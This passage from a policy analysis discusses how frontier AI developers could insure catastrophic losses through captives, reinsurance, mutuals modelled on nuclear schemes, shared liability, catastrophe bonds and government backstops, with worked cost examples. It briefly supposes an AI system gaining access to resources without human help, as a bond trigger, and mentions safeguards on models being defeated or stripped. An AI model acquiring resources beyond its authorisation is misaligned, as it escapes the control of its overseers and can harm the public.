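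Failing the tests would not stop the captive from operating, buying reinsurance or paying victims. The parent would lose a deduction of $2 million a year, worth $420,000 at the 21% federal corporate tax rate. The net loss would be smaller, because a captive taxed in the United States would owe tax on the premium it received, which would largely cancel the parent's saving from the deduction. American insurers also cannot deduct reserves for disasters that have not yet happened. Tax is therefore a poor reason for a developer to set up a captive for catastrophes or to avoid one.

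### Effects on victims and on precautions

The tax cases also help explain how a captive affects a developer's incentives. In the example, precautions costing $15 million a year would halve the chance of an accident but save the developer only $10 million in expected damages.

If a developer with $10 billion moves $1 billion into a captive, the developer and the captive together can still pay $10 billion after an accident. The precautions still save $10 million, so the developer still declines them. The captive's premium doesn't change this, because the developer is paying it to itself.

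Now suppose the captive buys $6 billion of reinsurance from unrelated companies, which brings the money available for victims to $16 billion. If the reinsurers charge exactly their expected loss, the cover costs $12 million a year without the precautions and $6 million with them. The precautions save the developer $6 million in premiums and $10 million in expected damages. This $16 million total is more than the precautions cost, so the developer takes them.

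| Arrangement | Money for victims after a $20 billion accident | Yearly saving from precautions | Worth $15 million a year? |
|---|---|---|---|
| General funds only | $10 billion | $10 million | No |
| $1 billion moved into a captive | $10 billion | $10 million | No |
| Captive plus $6 billion of reinsurance at a fixed price | $16 billion | $10 million | No |
| Captive plus $6 billion of reinsurance at a price that tracks risk | $16 billion | $16 million | Yes |

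If reinsurers charged a fixed price, victims would receive more money but the developer would have no more reason to be careful. To base the price on the risk, reinsurers would have to find out whether the developer had taken the precautions and estimate how much they helped, which is difficult for a risk that has never produced a claim.

The developer also has little reason to buy the reinsurance, because the extra $6 billion would go to victims it could not otherwise have paid. Its expected costs would be $31 million a year with the reinsurance and the precautions, compared with $20 million if it had neither. If investors wanted 2% a year for keeping the $6 billion available, that would add $120 million a year. A developer that cared only about its own expected costs would therefore buy the reinsurance only if a law, customer or investor required it.

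A developer rich enough to pay the full $20 billion itself would take the precautions without any insurance. Self-insurance also avoids moral hazard, the tendency to take less care once someone else bears the loss. Trout notes that moral hazard tends to grow with the amount of cover, but that pattern applies to cover from outsiders. A captive that keeps all its risk creates no moral hazard, however high its limit, because its owner still bears every loss.

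In purely financial terms, a self-insured developer has good incentives to prevent accidents it can afford, but poor incentives to prevent larger ones. The same is true if it uses a captive without reinsurance. Such a captive also lacks the outside scrutiny of a commercial insurer, which can inspect the developer and refuse cover if its safety practices are poor. Trout's proposal for compulsory insurance would therefore bar developers from using a pure captive to meet the requirement.

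### The case for captives

The example assumes that the developer still has its $10 billion at the time of the accident and owes money only to the victims. Real developers spend heavily and have other creditors. Anthropic's cloud computing agreements commit it to pay around $450 billion over the next seven to ten years, mostly under contracts it cannot cancel, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by thezvi, who estimates its computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. Both figures are several times the cash and short-term investments it held in June 2026. Anthropic presumably expects to pay most of these bills from future revenue, but a catastrophe could reduce that revenue without reducing the bills. SpaceX had $29.1 billion of debt at the end of March 2026, so its lenders might also compete with victims for its money.

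A captive can protect some money from these other demands. If the developer in the example spent its other $9 billion on a failed training project and then caused an accident, victims could still collect $1 billion from the captive, whereas they might get nothing if the developer had relied on its general funds alone.

The captive would help victims less if the developer had not spent the money but also owed a lot to other creditors. Suppose the developer goes bankrupt with $10 billion in assets, owing $20 billion to victims and $20 billion to lenders and suppliers, all with equal priority. Without a captive, everyone is paid 25 cents on the dollar, and the victims receive $5 billion. With a captive, the victims first receive $1 billion from the policy, then share the parent's remaining $9 billion with the other creditors, for a total of about $5.4 billion.

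This protection depends on the captive having enough money and keeping it. The summary of *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms* points out that a large claim can drain an underfunded captive and leave the parent exposed. The parent could also withdraw the money as dividends before an accident. $1 billion is small compared with the harm in the example, so a captive would have to be much larger to make a real difference to the victims.

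Captives can also provide cover that nobody else sells. If commercial insurers exclude harm from generative AI, a developer's captive can issue a policy that includes it. Such a policy could be useful when a customer requires proof of insurance, particularly if a fronting insurer issues it on the captive's behalf. Setting up the captive would force the developer to commission an estimate of its catastrophic risk and show it to a regulator. The estimate might be rough, but a company that pays for losses from general funds may never have to produce one.

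A captive's greatest potential advantage is access to reinsurance. Reinsurers mostly sell to insurance companies, so a developer without a captive usually has to reach them through a commercial insurer. With a captive, the developer can approach reinsurers directly, keep the first layer of losses itself and ask several reinsurers to share the layers above. Reinsurers may be more willing to take part if the developer would lose $1 billion before they paid anything.

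Even a small amount of outside cover could have some value beyond the payout. According to Hindustan Times, insurers sell policies to the major AI companies partly to reassure regulators and investors, because a policy shows that an outsider has assessed the risk and is willing to carry some of it. A captive cannot give that reassurance by itself, but its reinsurers could if they had tested the developer's models.

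Access to reinsurers does not guarantee that they will sell much cover. The $6 billion in the example is 20 times the largest amount that any frontier developer has reportedly obtained for AI risks. Reinsurers would also still face accumulation risk if the developer bought through a captive. If they refused, the captive would have only the developer's money to pay claims, unless other companies agreed to share the risk.

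## Mutual insurers and shared liability among developers

Frontier developers could share their risks by forming a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders. Each member would pay premiums, and together they would pay for an accident that any one of them caused. Such a mutual would be a group captive, a captive with several owners. Unlike a single developer's captive, it would add money from other companies, giving them a reason to care how safe the developer is.

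Trout and colleagues call mutuals a promising way to insure AI catastrophes, partly because they do not expect traditional insurers to supply most of the money. The main precedent is American nuclear power, where plant owners run a mutual that covers damage to their own plants, and federal law makes them share the cost of harm to the public.

### Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited

Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL) covers physical damage to its members' plants and the income they lose as a result, but it does not compensate the plants' neighbours. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, began requiring such property insurance after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, because it worried that owners might be unable to pay for the cleanup. Each site must now have at least $1.06 billion of cover, which only NEIL provides, according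 to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*.

A mutual fails if its members cannot or will not pay after a large loss. NEIL guards against this in several ways, according to AM Best, which rates insurers' financial strength. NEIL aims to hold enough money to pay two losses at the full policy limit. If it needs more, it can stop returning surplus money to members and charge each member ten times its annual premium. It has never had to make this charge. Members must have an investment-grade credit rating or post collateral, so they should be able to pay.

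NEIL also uses nuclear engineers to help members prevent accidents. Members must join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which the industry inspects its own plants and shares good practice. The institute can put pressure on a careless member. In one case Trout cites, a utility ignored the institute's warnings, so the institute took its concerns to the utility's board and the NRC. The utility's chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

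### The Price-Anderson Act

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 to ensure that members of the public harmed by a nuclear accident could collect compensation, and to reassure companies that feared ruinous claims (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, *The Price-Anderson Act*, 2021). The Act makes reactor owners responsible for all the damages that courts award to the public, but caps the total. After a severe release of radiation, owners must also give up most of their legal defences.

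For a large reactor, the money comes from these sources:

| Part of the loss | Who pays |
|---|---|
| First $500 million | The site's private insurance |
| Next $15.0 billion | All operators, at up to $158 million for each of 95 reactors |
| Next $0.75 billion | The same operators, through a surcharge of up to 5% |
| Above about $16.3 billion | Nobody, unless Congress approves more money |

American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), a pool of US insurers and reinsurers, sells the private policy. The average premium was about $1.5 million per site in 2025, or 0.3% of the $500 million limit. According to ANI's *Insurance*, that limit covers all accidents over the site's lifetime.

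The operators pay through retrospective assessments, so they owe nothing until an accident exhausts the private policy. They then owe the same amount for every large reactor, however safe it is. Once payments pass 15% of the pool, a federal court has to approve a plan for which claims to pay first. The pool included 94 operating reactors and one retired reactor when the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published these figures in July 2025. It may have grown slightly since then, as the NRC's *NRC Issues Annual Assessments for Nation’s Nuclear Plants* (2026) counts 95 operating reactors.

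Victims of a large accident might wait years for this money. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) notes that capping an operator's payments at $24.7 million per reactor each year protects its finances but could delay compensation. All the operators together would pay about $2.3 billion a year, so they would need more than six years to pay the full $15 billion. Some operators might also default. The policy wording in eCFR's *§ 140.109 Appendix I* limits victims to the assessments that the insurers receive, plus any contingent amount that the insurers themselves owe.

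Trout and colleagues describe the government as the third layer of this system, but for large reactors Congress has committed only to deciding whether victims need more help. The Act does not specify where the money would come from.

The system has worked well for small accidents. At Three Mile Island, insurers had $140 million available and were ready to help families by the time Pennsylvania's governor recommended that pregnant women and families with young children leave the area. They advanced money for living expenses, reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages, and later settled a class action. The last lawsuit ended in 2003, and the total cost was about $71 million. No accident has used the operators' assessments, so nobody knows how smoothly the industry would pay $15 billion.

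Critics call the cap on liability a subsidy, because it spares the industry the full cost of the worst accidents. The 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan caused more than $90 billion of damage to the public, according to media reports cited by the Congressional Research Service. Liability for a similar three-reactor accident in the United States would be capped at $47.8 billion. Supporters reply that victims have a secure source of compensation at little cost to taxpayers.

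The Act also leaves some questions about who is liable unsettled. Federal appeals courts disagree about whether a company that followed federal safety rules can still owe damages under state law. In May 2026 the Supreme Court declined to resolve this, according to National Law Review's *Supreme Court Leaves Door Open to State-Law-Based Tort Liability for Nuclear Licensees* (2026). Victims would face the same problem with a similar fund for AI, because they could draw on the shared money only after a court decided that a developer owed them damages.

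### A mutual for frontier developers

Trout does not expect developers to form a mutual without legal pressure. His 2025 proposal would require the few leading developers to carry at least about $2 billion of liability insurance against specified catastrophes, from an insurer with a high financial strength rating. He concludes from conversations with insurers that a few might offer up to a few hundred million dollars each, for annual premiums of 6% to 10% of the limit. He expects the market to fail much above $500 million. The requirement would therefore give developers a strong reason to insure each other.

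If the mutual followed NEIL's rules, it would check applicants' finances and safety practices before admitting them, and require developers with weak credit ratings to post collateral.

Suppose five developers join a mutual and each buys $2 billion of cover. If each used its own captive instead, the five captives would need nearly $10 billion of capital in total. The mutual could start with $2 billion, or $400 million from each member, if it expected no more than one accident at a time. To pay two full losses, as NEIL can, it would need $800 million from each.

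With a 0.2% yearly chance of an accident, each member's expected loss is $4 million a year. The mutual would charge careless members more than this and careful ones less, and return any surplus. It would also need the right to demand a fixed sum after an accident, such as another $400 million from each member, because NEIL's right to charge ten times the annual premium would raise only $200 million from all five.

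The mutual's inspectors would test models and check how well each developer guarded them against theft and misuse. Trout suggests that developers could lend the mutual engineers, as nuclear companies have done in similar programmes. This would help provide expertise that is hard for outside insurers to get, because most people who understand frontier models work for the companies that build them.

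If a member refused to fix a serious fault, the mutual could raise the member's premium and eventually expel it. Expulsion is a strong threat only if insurance is compulsory, since an expelled developer could otherwise carry on without cover. The contract would also have to keep former members liable for accidents that happened while they belonged, or members could escape a large bill by resigning.

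Trout argues that mutuals have the best record of any type of insurer at preventing losses, but he warns that a mutual with a monopoly might prefer to keep standards low. Under a negligence rule, courts often judge a company's care by comparing it with normal practice in the industry, so stricter practices at one developer could make the others look negligent. Trout therefore favours strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful.

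### A compulsory pool of insurers

Trout proposes that lawmakers threaten developers with a joint underwriting association if they refuse to form a mutual. In such an association, many insurers jointly cover a risk that the ordinary market avoids. Insurance regulators must approve it, and insurers may be required to join. Trout expects it to charge developers much higher premiums than a mutual would and probably to do less to prevent accidents, though still more than the other types of insurer he considers.

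Trout's model is American Nuclear Insurers (ANI). Its engineers inspect plants during design, construction and operation, and recommend ways to reduce risk, according to ANI's *Engineering for Safety*. ANI charges more for sites that do badly in its inspections, and Trout cites evidence that its ratings agree fairly well with those of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the industry's own institute. This suggests that a pool of outside insurers can learn to distinguish safe operators from careless ones.

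ANI's record is less encouraging about how much cover such a pool would provide. Trout notes that ANI's maximum cover, adjusted for inflation, has not grown substantially since 1957. To reach $2 billion, an AI pool would have to offer four times ANI's present limit, for a technology that changes much faster than nuclear power.

Trout also presents ANI as a case of forcing insurers to offer cover, but the history he gives seems closer to a bargain. Insurers pooled their money in exchange for a law that clarified who was liable, required nuclear plants to buy insurance and promised government help with larger losses. AI insurers would probably ask for something similar.

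### Shared residual liability

Developers could also share losses without forming an insurer. Every frontier developer would owe a share of the losses from any catastrophe that one of them caused. Benjamin Gil Friedman wrote about this idea in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, a 2025 paper that Trout cites. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) suggests it for harms too large for ordinary insurance. Trout and colleagues describe a version in which the other developers pay only what the developer at fault cannot.

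Suppose the law requires each of five developers like the one in the running example to pay up to $2 billion when another cannot pay for its accident in full. If one developer causes a $20 billion accident, it pays its $10 billion and becomes insolvent. The other four pay a total of $8 billion, so victims receive $18 billion.

The $15 million precautions, which halve the chance of an accident, still save the developer that takes them only $10 million a year. But they now also save each of the other four developers an expected $2 million a year. The total saving of $18 million is more than the precautions cost, so the five developers would gain if all of them took the precautions.

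They might not do so without an agreement. The table shows one developer's expected yearly cost, including its precautions, the damages it pays for its own accidents and its share of the others' accidents.

| One developer's choice | Other four take precautions | Other four do not |
|---|---|---|
| Takes precautions | $33 million | $41 million |
| Does not take precautions | $28 million | $36 million |

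Each developer saves $5 million by skipping the precautions, whatever the others do. If all of them skip the precautions, each pays $36 million, compared with $33 million if all of them take the precautions. Shared liability therefore gives developers a reason to insist that the others take precautions, but they still need a way to enforce this.

A mutual could give developers an incentive to take precautions by making them a condition of membership, or by charging each member for the expected cost of its accidents to the others. That charge would be $16 million a year without precautions and $8 million with them. A developer that spent $15 million on precautions would then save $18 million, $8 million from the lower charge and $10 million in expected damages. This works only if inspectors can tell whether the developer has taken the precautions.

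Weil compares shared liability to the Price-Anderson assessments, but copying them closely would weaken developers' incentive to take precautions. Reactor operators pay equal shares even if the one at fault could afford more. If each of the five AI developers owed at most $2 billion for any accident, including its own, victims would receive $10 billion instead of $18 billion. A developer's precautions against its own accidents would save it only $2 million a year in damages, down from $10 million. To preserve the incentive, the law would have to take the assets of the developer at fault before charging the others.

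In 2024, Trout proposed capping liability for AI catastrophes to keep insurance affordable, but with the cap well above what the developer could be expected to pay. He thought raising the cap much above $200 billion would probably not make developers more careful.

### Differences from nuclear power

Because there are so few frontier developers, each one's solvency matters much more. If one of the four paying developers in the example defaulted, victims would lose a quarter of the shared money, compared with about 1% if one reactor's assessment went unpaid. To raise the $15 billion that reactor operators could owe, four developers would have to pay $3.75 billion each. That is less than 3% of the cash and short-term investments Anthropic held in June 2026, but it could bankrupt a smaller company.

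Lawmakers could add members by including smaller developers, but they would have to set a cutoff. Price-Anderson assessments apply only to reactors of at least 100 megawatts. A proposed plant with six 77-megawatt reactors would therefore owe no assessments, although its total capacity would be 462 megawatts. A similar cutoff for AI might exempt a small developer whose model could cause a catastrophe.

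Rivalry between developers is a harder problem. Most American nuclear utilities were regional monopolies when the industry set up its first mutual in 1973, so they had little to gain from each other's troubles. An AI developer might lose $2 billion because of a rival's accident but gain more than that from new customers. Members could also use the mutual against each other, for example by demanding tests that only the richest could afford. However, developers that would like to slow down but fear falling behind might welcome rules that bind everyone.

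Inspections would expose trade secrets such as training methods and unreleased models, and an engineer on loan from a competitor would take that knowledge back to their employer. The mutual could rely on permanent staff and give members only a summary of each inspection, but it would then lose some of the expertise and peer pressure that make a mutual attractive. Developers might also hide near misses from the mutual if they thought rivals would find out.

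Antitrust law limits what competitors may agree on. A joint rule against stealing customers' data would probably carry little legal risk, but an agreement to delay new models could look like a cartel. Expelling a member would also be risky if developers could not operate without the mutual's insurance. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985), the Supreme Court held that a buying cooperative does not automatically break the law by expelling a member, but that the Court might treat a group more strictly if it controls something its competitors need. A law that created the mutual could exempt its safety rules from antitrust claims and let expelled developers appeal to a regulator.

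A shared liability scheme may be unable to make foreign developers pay. The NRC can impose assessments on American reactor operators because they need its licence to operate. A Chinese developer with no American business could ignore a similar assessment, even if criminals used its model to attack American hospitals. American developers would understandably object to covering those losses if the Chinese company didn't contribute to the scheme.

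Models with downloadable weights cause a related problem even when the developer is a member, because anyone who has copied the weights can remove the safeguards and run the model on their own computers. Canceling the developer's policy would not let the mutual recall those copies. Weil suggests that insurers reassess a developer when it moves to releasing weights openly. The reassessment would have to happen before the release, and the premium would have to reflect years of possible misuse.

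The most serious difference is that one event could lead to claims against every member. If criminals found a technique that defeated the safeguards on all five developers' models, each could face its own $20 billion claim. The mutual with $2 billion of capital would then owe $10 billion. Shared residual liability would not help, because all five developers would already be insolvent.

An accident at one developer could weaken the others. Trout and colleagues warn that a catastrophic AI failure could lower share prices, tighten credit and bring new restrictions on the industry. Developers would then owe the mutual their assessments just as their income fell and borrowing became harder. Google could draw on its advertising business, but OpenAI and Anthropic depend mainly on their models. A mutual would therefore need money from outside the AI industry to pay victims reliably after such an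 event.

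## Catastrophe bonds and government backstops

Investors outside the AI industry could supply some of the missing money by buying catastrophe bonds, losing their principal if a specified disaster happens. A government could supply more through a backstop, a promise to pay losses above a set amount.

Either could cover the last $2 billion of the $20 billion loss in the shared liability example, which the five developers left unpaid.

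### How a catastrophe bond works

Insurers have used catastrophe bonds since the 1990s, mainly for hurricanes and earthquakes. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026), an article by Daniel Reti and Gabriel Weil, proposes them for frontier developers. A bond for the last $2 billion would work roughly like this:

1. The developer is the sponsor, the party that wants the protection. It chooses the disaster, the amount and the term, which is typically about three years.
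2. A special-purpose issuer, a company that exists only for this deal, sells $2 billion of bonds to hedge funds and other large investors.
3. The issuer puts the $2 billion in a collateral trust, which holds safe assets such as Treasury bills.
4. Investors receive a regular coupon. Part of it is the interest on the collateral. The rest, called the spread, comes from the developer and is equivalent to an insurance premium.
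5. The contract defines a trigger, the condition for a payout. An independent firm checks whether an event has met it.
6. If so, the trust releases some or all of the collateral, and investors lose that much. The money should go directly to a fund for victims, because other creditors could claim anything that reached a bankrupt developer.
7. If the term ends without a disaster, investors get their principal back.

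Unlike a competitor's promise to pay an assessment, the collateral is in place before an accident, and Treasury bills should hold their value even if AI shares crash. Hurricanes rarely move the stock market, but an AI disaster could cause investors to lose money on the bond and their technology shares at once. AI Frontiers suggests that investors could offset this risk by betting against technology shares. They would probably also want a higher spread.

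### Which trigger an AI disaster could meet

| Trigger | When the bond pays | Likely speed | Main difficulty for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual losses | The sponsor's own losses or liabilities pass a set amount | Years, if courts must decide | Victims have to prove that the developer is liable |
| Index | Losses across the industry pass a set amount | Months or longer | Someone has to decide which losses AI caused |
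| Measured event | A measurement, such as the length of an outage, passes a threshold | Days or weeks | The event may not match the harm |

A trigger based on court awards would match the developer's legal liability most closely. But the last lawsuit over Three Mile Island ended 24 years after the accident, and few investors would leave their money in a trust for that long.

An index of AI losses avoids disputes over which developer was at fault. AI Frontiers warns that it could weaken each developer's incentive to prevent failures, because developers would share the cost of one another's failures. There could still be disputes over which losses to count. For example, if criminals used a model to write part of the code that shut down a power grid, whoever compiled the index would have to decide whether the blackout was an AI loss.

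A parametric trigger, which is a measured event, is the only type of trigger likely to pay within weeks, but it suits some AI disasters much better than others. Outside monitors could easily establish that a developer's service had been down for 72 hours. AI Frontiers gives the example of a trigger based on an AI system gaining access to resources above a set amount without human help. The evidence for that might be in the developer's own logs, so investors would want an independent party to hold copies.

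Misuse is harder for a bond to cover, and a biological attack is one of the hardest cases. A health agency could count the deaths from an engineered virus, but the count would not show whether an AI model had helped to make the virus, or whose model it was. The contract could avoid that question by paying for any engineered outbreak above a certain size. Victims would then get their money quickly, but the developer would also be paying for protection against attacks that did not involve AI. A long outage is therefore the easiest AI disaster for a bond to cover without years of dispute.

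A bond with a measurable trigger can still fail to pay for a disaster it was meant to cover. The World Bank's pandemic bonds, sold in 2017, paid nothing for an Ebola outbreak that killed more than 2,000 people in the Democratic Republic of Congo, because too few people died in a second country. Insurers call this mismatch between payout and loss "basis risk".

AI Frontiers suggests combining two triggers, so that a measured event would move the money into escrow and a court's finding of liability would release it. This would stop investors from taking their principal back during the lawsuit, but victims would still have to wait for the court. Releasing part of the money immediately for emergency expenses would help, although investors would want to be paid for the risk that the court later cleared the developer.

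### A spread that depends on safety

Under the AI Frontiers proposal, each developer would pay a base rate plus a surcharge based on its score on a Catastrophic Risk Index. The index would measure the developer's safety practices and operational controls, much as a credit rating measures a borrower's ability to repay. Developers would have to publish risk data and accept outside audits before investors would buy the bonds.

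Nobody produces such an index yet. AI Frontiers cites METR, Apollo Research and the UK AI Safety Institute, which have developed tests for dangerous capabilities, and AVERI, a new institute for auditing frontier AI. An industry consortium or a standards authority would combine their findings into one score. A consortium run by developers would be scoring its own members. Reti may also have a commercial interest, since he runs Exona Lab, a startup that quantifies AI risk, according to his AI Frontiers profile, *Daniel Reti*.

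The proposal assumes that investors would expect to lose 2% of their money a year and would demand payments covering that loss plus a premium four to six times as large. Developers would therefore pay 10% to 14% of the bond's value each year. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the $50 million total would support $350 million to $500 million of collateral. AI Frontiers calls this amount a floor and says the market could reach $3 billion to $5 billion within years, helped by rules making the bonds compulsory.

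The $2 billion bond in the example would be at least four times the size of that initial market. With a 0.2% yearly chance of an accident that used up all the collateral, its expected loss is $4 million a year. At an illustrative spread of 6%, the developer would pay $120 million a year, 30 times the expected loss.

The AI Frontiers formula gives a much lower price for the same bond: a spread of 1.0% to 1.4%, or $20 million to $28 million a year. But investors would accept that price only if they believed the 0.2% risk estimate. If they suspected that the true chance was 1% and wanted an additional premium of five times that, the formula would give a spread of 6%. They would have no record of past accidents to check the estimate against, and the developer seeking protection would know far more about its models than they do.

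One advantage of a high spread is that even a fairly crude index could change the developer's decision, provided that it could detect the $15 million precautions at all. The precautions already save the developer $10 million a year in expected damages, so they need to save only another $5 million to be worthwhile. On a $2 billion bond, a surcharge cut of 0.25 percentage points would save that much.

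As with reinsurance, however, the developer would have little reason to buy the bond voluntarily.

### Why bonds cannot replace underwriting

Trout and colleagues doubt that bonds can do much of the work. They put catastrophe bonds at about 0.5% of the cyber insurance market, and blame the cost of having investors put up the full sum in advance. They also reject the idea that bond prices could reveal how dangerous AI is. Somebody would still have to assess the risk before investors could price it, so bonds cannot substitute for safety standards, audits and underwriting, the process by which an insurer decides whom to cover and at what price. (Weil is listed as an author of both works, but a listing in the later one does not imply agreement with all of it.)

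AI Frontiers accepts much of this, since its index is a form of underwriting. But it argues that a failure to sell the bonds at plausible prices would suggest that the risk was higher than developers or regulators had assumed. That inference is weak, because investors might also stay away if the trigger was vague or if they could buy hurricane bonds they understood better.

The 0.5% figure is weaker evidence about AI than it seems. Cyber bonds are new. The Geneva Association (2024) counted at least five insurers and reinsurers that had sold cyber risk to investors through bonds or similar deals since the start of 2023, including Hannover Re in a $100 million deal. Cyber bonds also compete with ordinary reinsurance. As of September 2026, nobody had issued a standard-format cyber catastrophe bond that year because reinsurance had become cheap, according to Artemis' *ILS will return to the cyber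 conversation in time* (2026). Reinsurers offer little cover for frontier AI, so AI bonds would face less competition, but fewer insurers' risk models would be available for them.

### The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act

A government does not need to keep $2 billion in a trust, because it can borrow after the disaster. It could therefore insure the last layer in the example for a price closer to the expected cost of $4 million a year. The main American model, apart from the nuclear scheme, is the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002.

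Before September 11, 2001, many business policies covered terrorism without naming it, much as they now cover AI. Insurers then added exclusions. Trout and colleagues describe how borrowers could no longer meet the insurance conditions in their bank loans, which halted major construction projects and grounded airliners. Congress responded with a programme that makes insurers offer terrorism cover to businesses and shares the largest losses with them:

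- **Certification and trigger.** The Treasury secretary must certify an act of terrorism, which requires more than $5 million of insured losses. Federal payments begin only if the industry's losses from certified acts pass $200 million in a year.
- **Deductible.** Each insurer first pays claims equal to 20% of its previous year's premiums for the kinds of insurance in the programme.
- **Shared losses.** The Treasury pays 80% of the insurer's claims above the deductible, and the insurer pays 20%.
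- **Cap.** Once insured losses reach $100 billion in a year, neither the Treasury nor an insurer that has met its deductible owes anything more.
- **Recoupment.** The Treasury recovers money later through surcharges on business policies. If the industry's total losses stay below an amount set by a formula in the law, it must collect 140% of what it paid. After larger attacks, it can choose not to recover some or all of the money.

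Suppose an insurer with $1 billion of relevant premiums receives $1.2 billion of claims. It pays the first $200 million and a fifth of the remaining $1 billion, for a total of $400 million. The Treasury pays the other $800 million. If the industry's losses are below the legal threshold, policyholders later pay $1.12 billion in surcharges.

The programme would cover few AI disasters. A terrorist attack on a city carried out with the help of a model might qualify, but an accident, or a ransomware attack by criminals who only wanted money, would not. The Treasury also shares only losses that private insurers cover, so an insurer that had excluded generative AI from a policy would have no claim to share.

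No certified attack has ever triggered the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program (Hemenway, 2026, *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop*). Congress originally meant it to expire in 2005 but has renewed it four times, and it now runs until the end of 2027. In June 2026, the House voted 373–15 for a bill that would extend it for another seven years and raise the certification threshold to $10 million starting in 2029 (ABA Banking Journal, 2026, *House advances ABA-backed bill to reauthorize Terrorism Risk Insurance Program*). On September 28, the Senate unanimously passed its own bill to extend the program to 2034. The two bills differ, so Congress still had to agree on one text.

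Insurers pushed for an early renewal of the terrorism backstop because policies they were already negotiating run past 2027. When the backstop lapsed briefly in December 2014, exclusions that insurers had filed in advance took effect automatically, and policyholders lost terrorism cover without notice, according to *Crapo joins bipartisan group of lawmakers to introduce legislation*, from Senator Crapo's office. An AI backstop with an expiry date could cause the same problem.

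A 2011 study by Erwann Michel-Kerjan and Paul Raschky, cited by Trout and colleagues, offers some evidence that the programme also creates moral hazard. Insurers pay nothing in advance for the federal protection, which Trout and colleagues call a "straight subsidy". An insurer that expects to pay only a fifth of its losses above the deductible has less reason to avoid covering too many buildings in one city centre. Recoupment does little to correct this, because customers of careful insurers pay the surcharge too.

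Supporters reply that the programme has cost taxpayers almost nothing, but no attack has been certified, so the low cost shows little about what the protection is worth. The problem could be worse for AI, because a developer decides how well to test and guard its models, while insurers and building owners can do only a little to stop terrorists.

### Proposals for an AI backstop

Stetler (2025), in *Reinsuring AI*, proposes three tiers of coverage: frontier developers would have to buy private liability insurance, an industry-run pool would absorb recurring losses short of a catastrophe, and the federal government would reinsure the most extreme events. To be eligible, developers would have to meet safety criteria, which regulators could update as the technology changed. Stetler draws on federal programmes for nuclear power, terrorism, crops and floods, and prefers this approach to a licensing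 system that depends on predicting which models will be dangerous.

If developers pooled only recurring losses, which ordinary insurers handle best, the government would have to step in as soon as private insurance ran out, possibly at a few hundred million dollars. Trout and colleagues propose that the private sector bear the first layers of loss from a catastrophe, with help from a mutual and bonds, before the government pays. In return for this backstop, the government could demand better security, more disclosure or a premium. It could also give insurers summary scores that no private evaluator could produce, drawn from its classified tests of whether models help with weapons or hacking.

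Other calls in 2026 were narrower. In a public comment in May, the Washington think tank FDD (2026) argued that cyber insurers cannot spread their risk because so many customers depend on the same few systems, and that the market would not fix this fast enough by itself. The same reasoning applies to businesses that share an AI model.

Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) want to copy a different part of the terrorism programme. Every year the Treasury describes an imaginary attack and requires all but the smallest insurers in the programme to estimate what it would cost them. The 2026 scenario combines a hijacked cargo plane that destroys data centres in Virginia with a cyberattack on a large cloud provider. In an earlier exercise, an attack on nuclear plants would have caused more than $240 billion of losses, well over twice the programme's cap.

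One proposal is to run a similar exercise for AI catastrophes, without committing the government to pay for any losses. It would be cheap, since the whole terrorism programme costs $4 million to $7 million a year to run. It would also give lawmakers a better idea of how large a backstop would have to be. But insurers would estimate the cost of a given disaster, not its probability, so the results would not be enough to set a premium.

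### Who pays for the worst losses

Trout (2024) argues in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* that governments already carry the risk of catastrophic AI losses, because after a major disaster they cannot credibly refuse to help victims or rescue an essential industry. Without a formal backstop, they collect no fee for carrying that risk and set no conditions. Trout is responding to the objection that a backstop would make taxpayers cover the losses of companies that keep the profits.

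The running example shows when each side is right. In it, a developer with $10 billion is deciding whether to spend $15 million on the precautions.

| Government's role | Developer's yearly fee without precautions | Fee with precautions | Developer's yearly saving from precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No backstop | $0 | $0 | $10 million |
| Free backstop above $10 billion | $0 | $0 | $10 million |
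| Free backstop above $5 billion | $0 | $0 | $5 million |
| Backstop above $10 billion for a flat fee | $20 million | $20 million | $10 million |
| Backstop above $10 billion for a fee that tracks risk | $20 million | $10 million | $20 million |

Only the last arrangement makes the precautions worth $15 million to the developer. A free backstop above $10 billion does not make the developer less careful, because it could never have paid those losses itself. The backstop directly benefits victims, but the developer may gain indirectly if lawmakers, knowing that victims would be paid, allow a project they would otherwise have stopped.

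A free government backstop for losses above $5 billion subsidizes the developer, because it covers damages the developer could afford to pay. The threshold therefore has to depend on the developer's wealth. For a developer as rich as Anthropic, a backstop that started at $10 billion would cover most of the losses the developer could pay on its own.

To set a fee that tracks risk, Trout would have an agency estimate the damage from various disasters and survey experts, including the developers, on how likely each disaster is. Developers would pay the fee for each training run. The survey would use a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum, which rewards respondents whose answers turn out to be more common than the group predicted. If respondents expected 10% of the group to put the risk above a certain level and 25% did, those 25% would earn a reward. In theory, each person does best by answering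 honestly if they expect most others to do the same.

Developers would still want to understate the risk to reduce their fees. Trout suggests offering much larger rewards for honest answers, or ignoring a developer's own answers when setting its fee. Independent experts would make up most of the respondents, and developers that colluded would face heavy fines. Trout acknowledges that the method needs more testing. The method also cannot correct a mistake that most of the experts share.

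The fee would have to depend on safeguards as well as model size. Trout criticises the old federal fees for nuclear plants because they were based on a plant's maximum power output, which gave operators no reason to run it more safely. A fee based mainly on computing power would have the same flaw.

Trout's argument is a stronger case for charging developers than for protecting them, because a government could compensate victims and still let the developer's shareholders lose everything. Trout accepts that the argument does not extend to a disaster that threatened human survival, since the government would be unable to pay for that either.

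Politics could undermine even a well-designed fee. Congress cancelled $16 billion of the federal flood insurance programme's debt in 2017, after premiums did not cover its claims. A few rich developers would have a strong interest in lobbying for a lower AI fee, while the taxpayers who bore the risk might not notice the difference until a disaster.

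## Whether an insurer makes a developer safer

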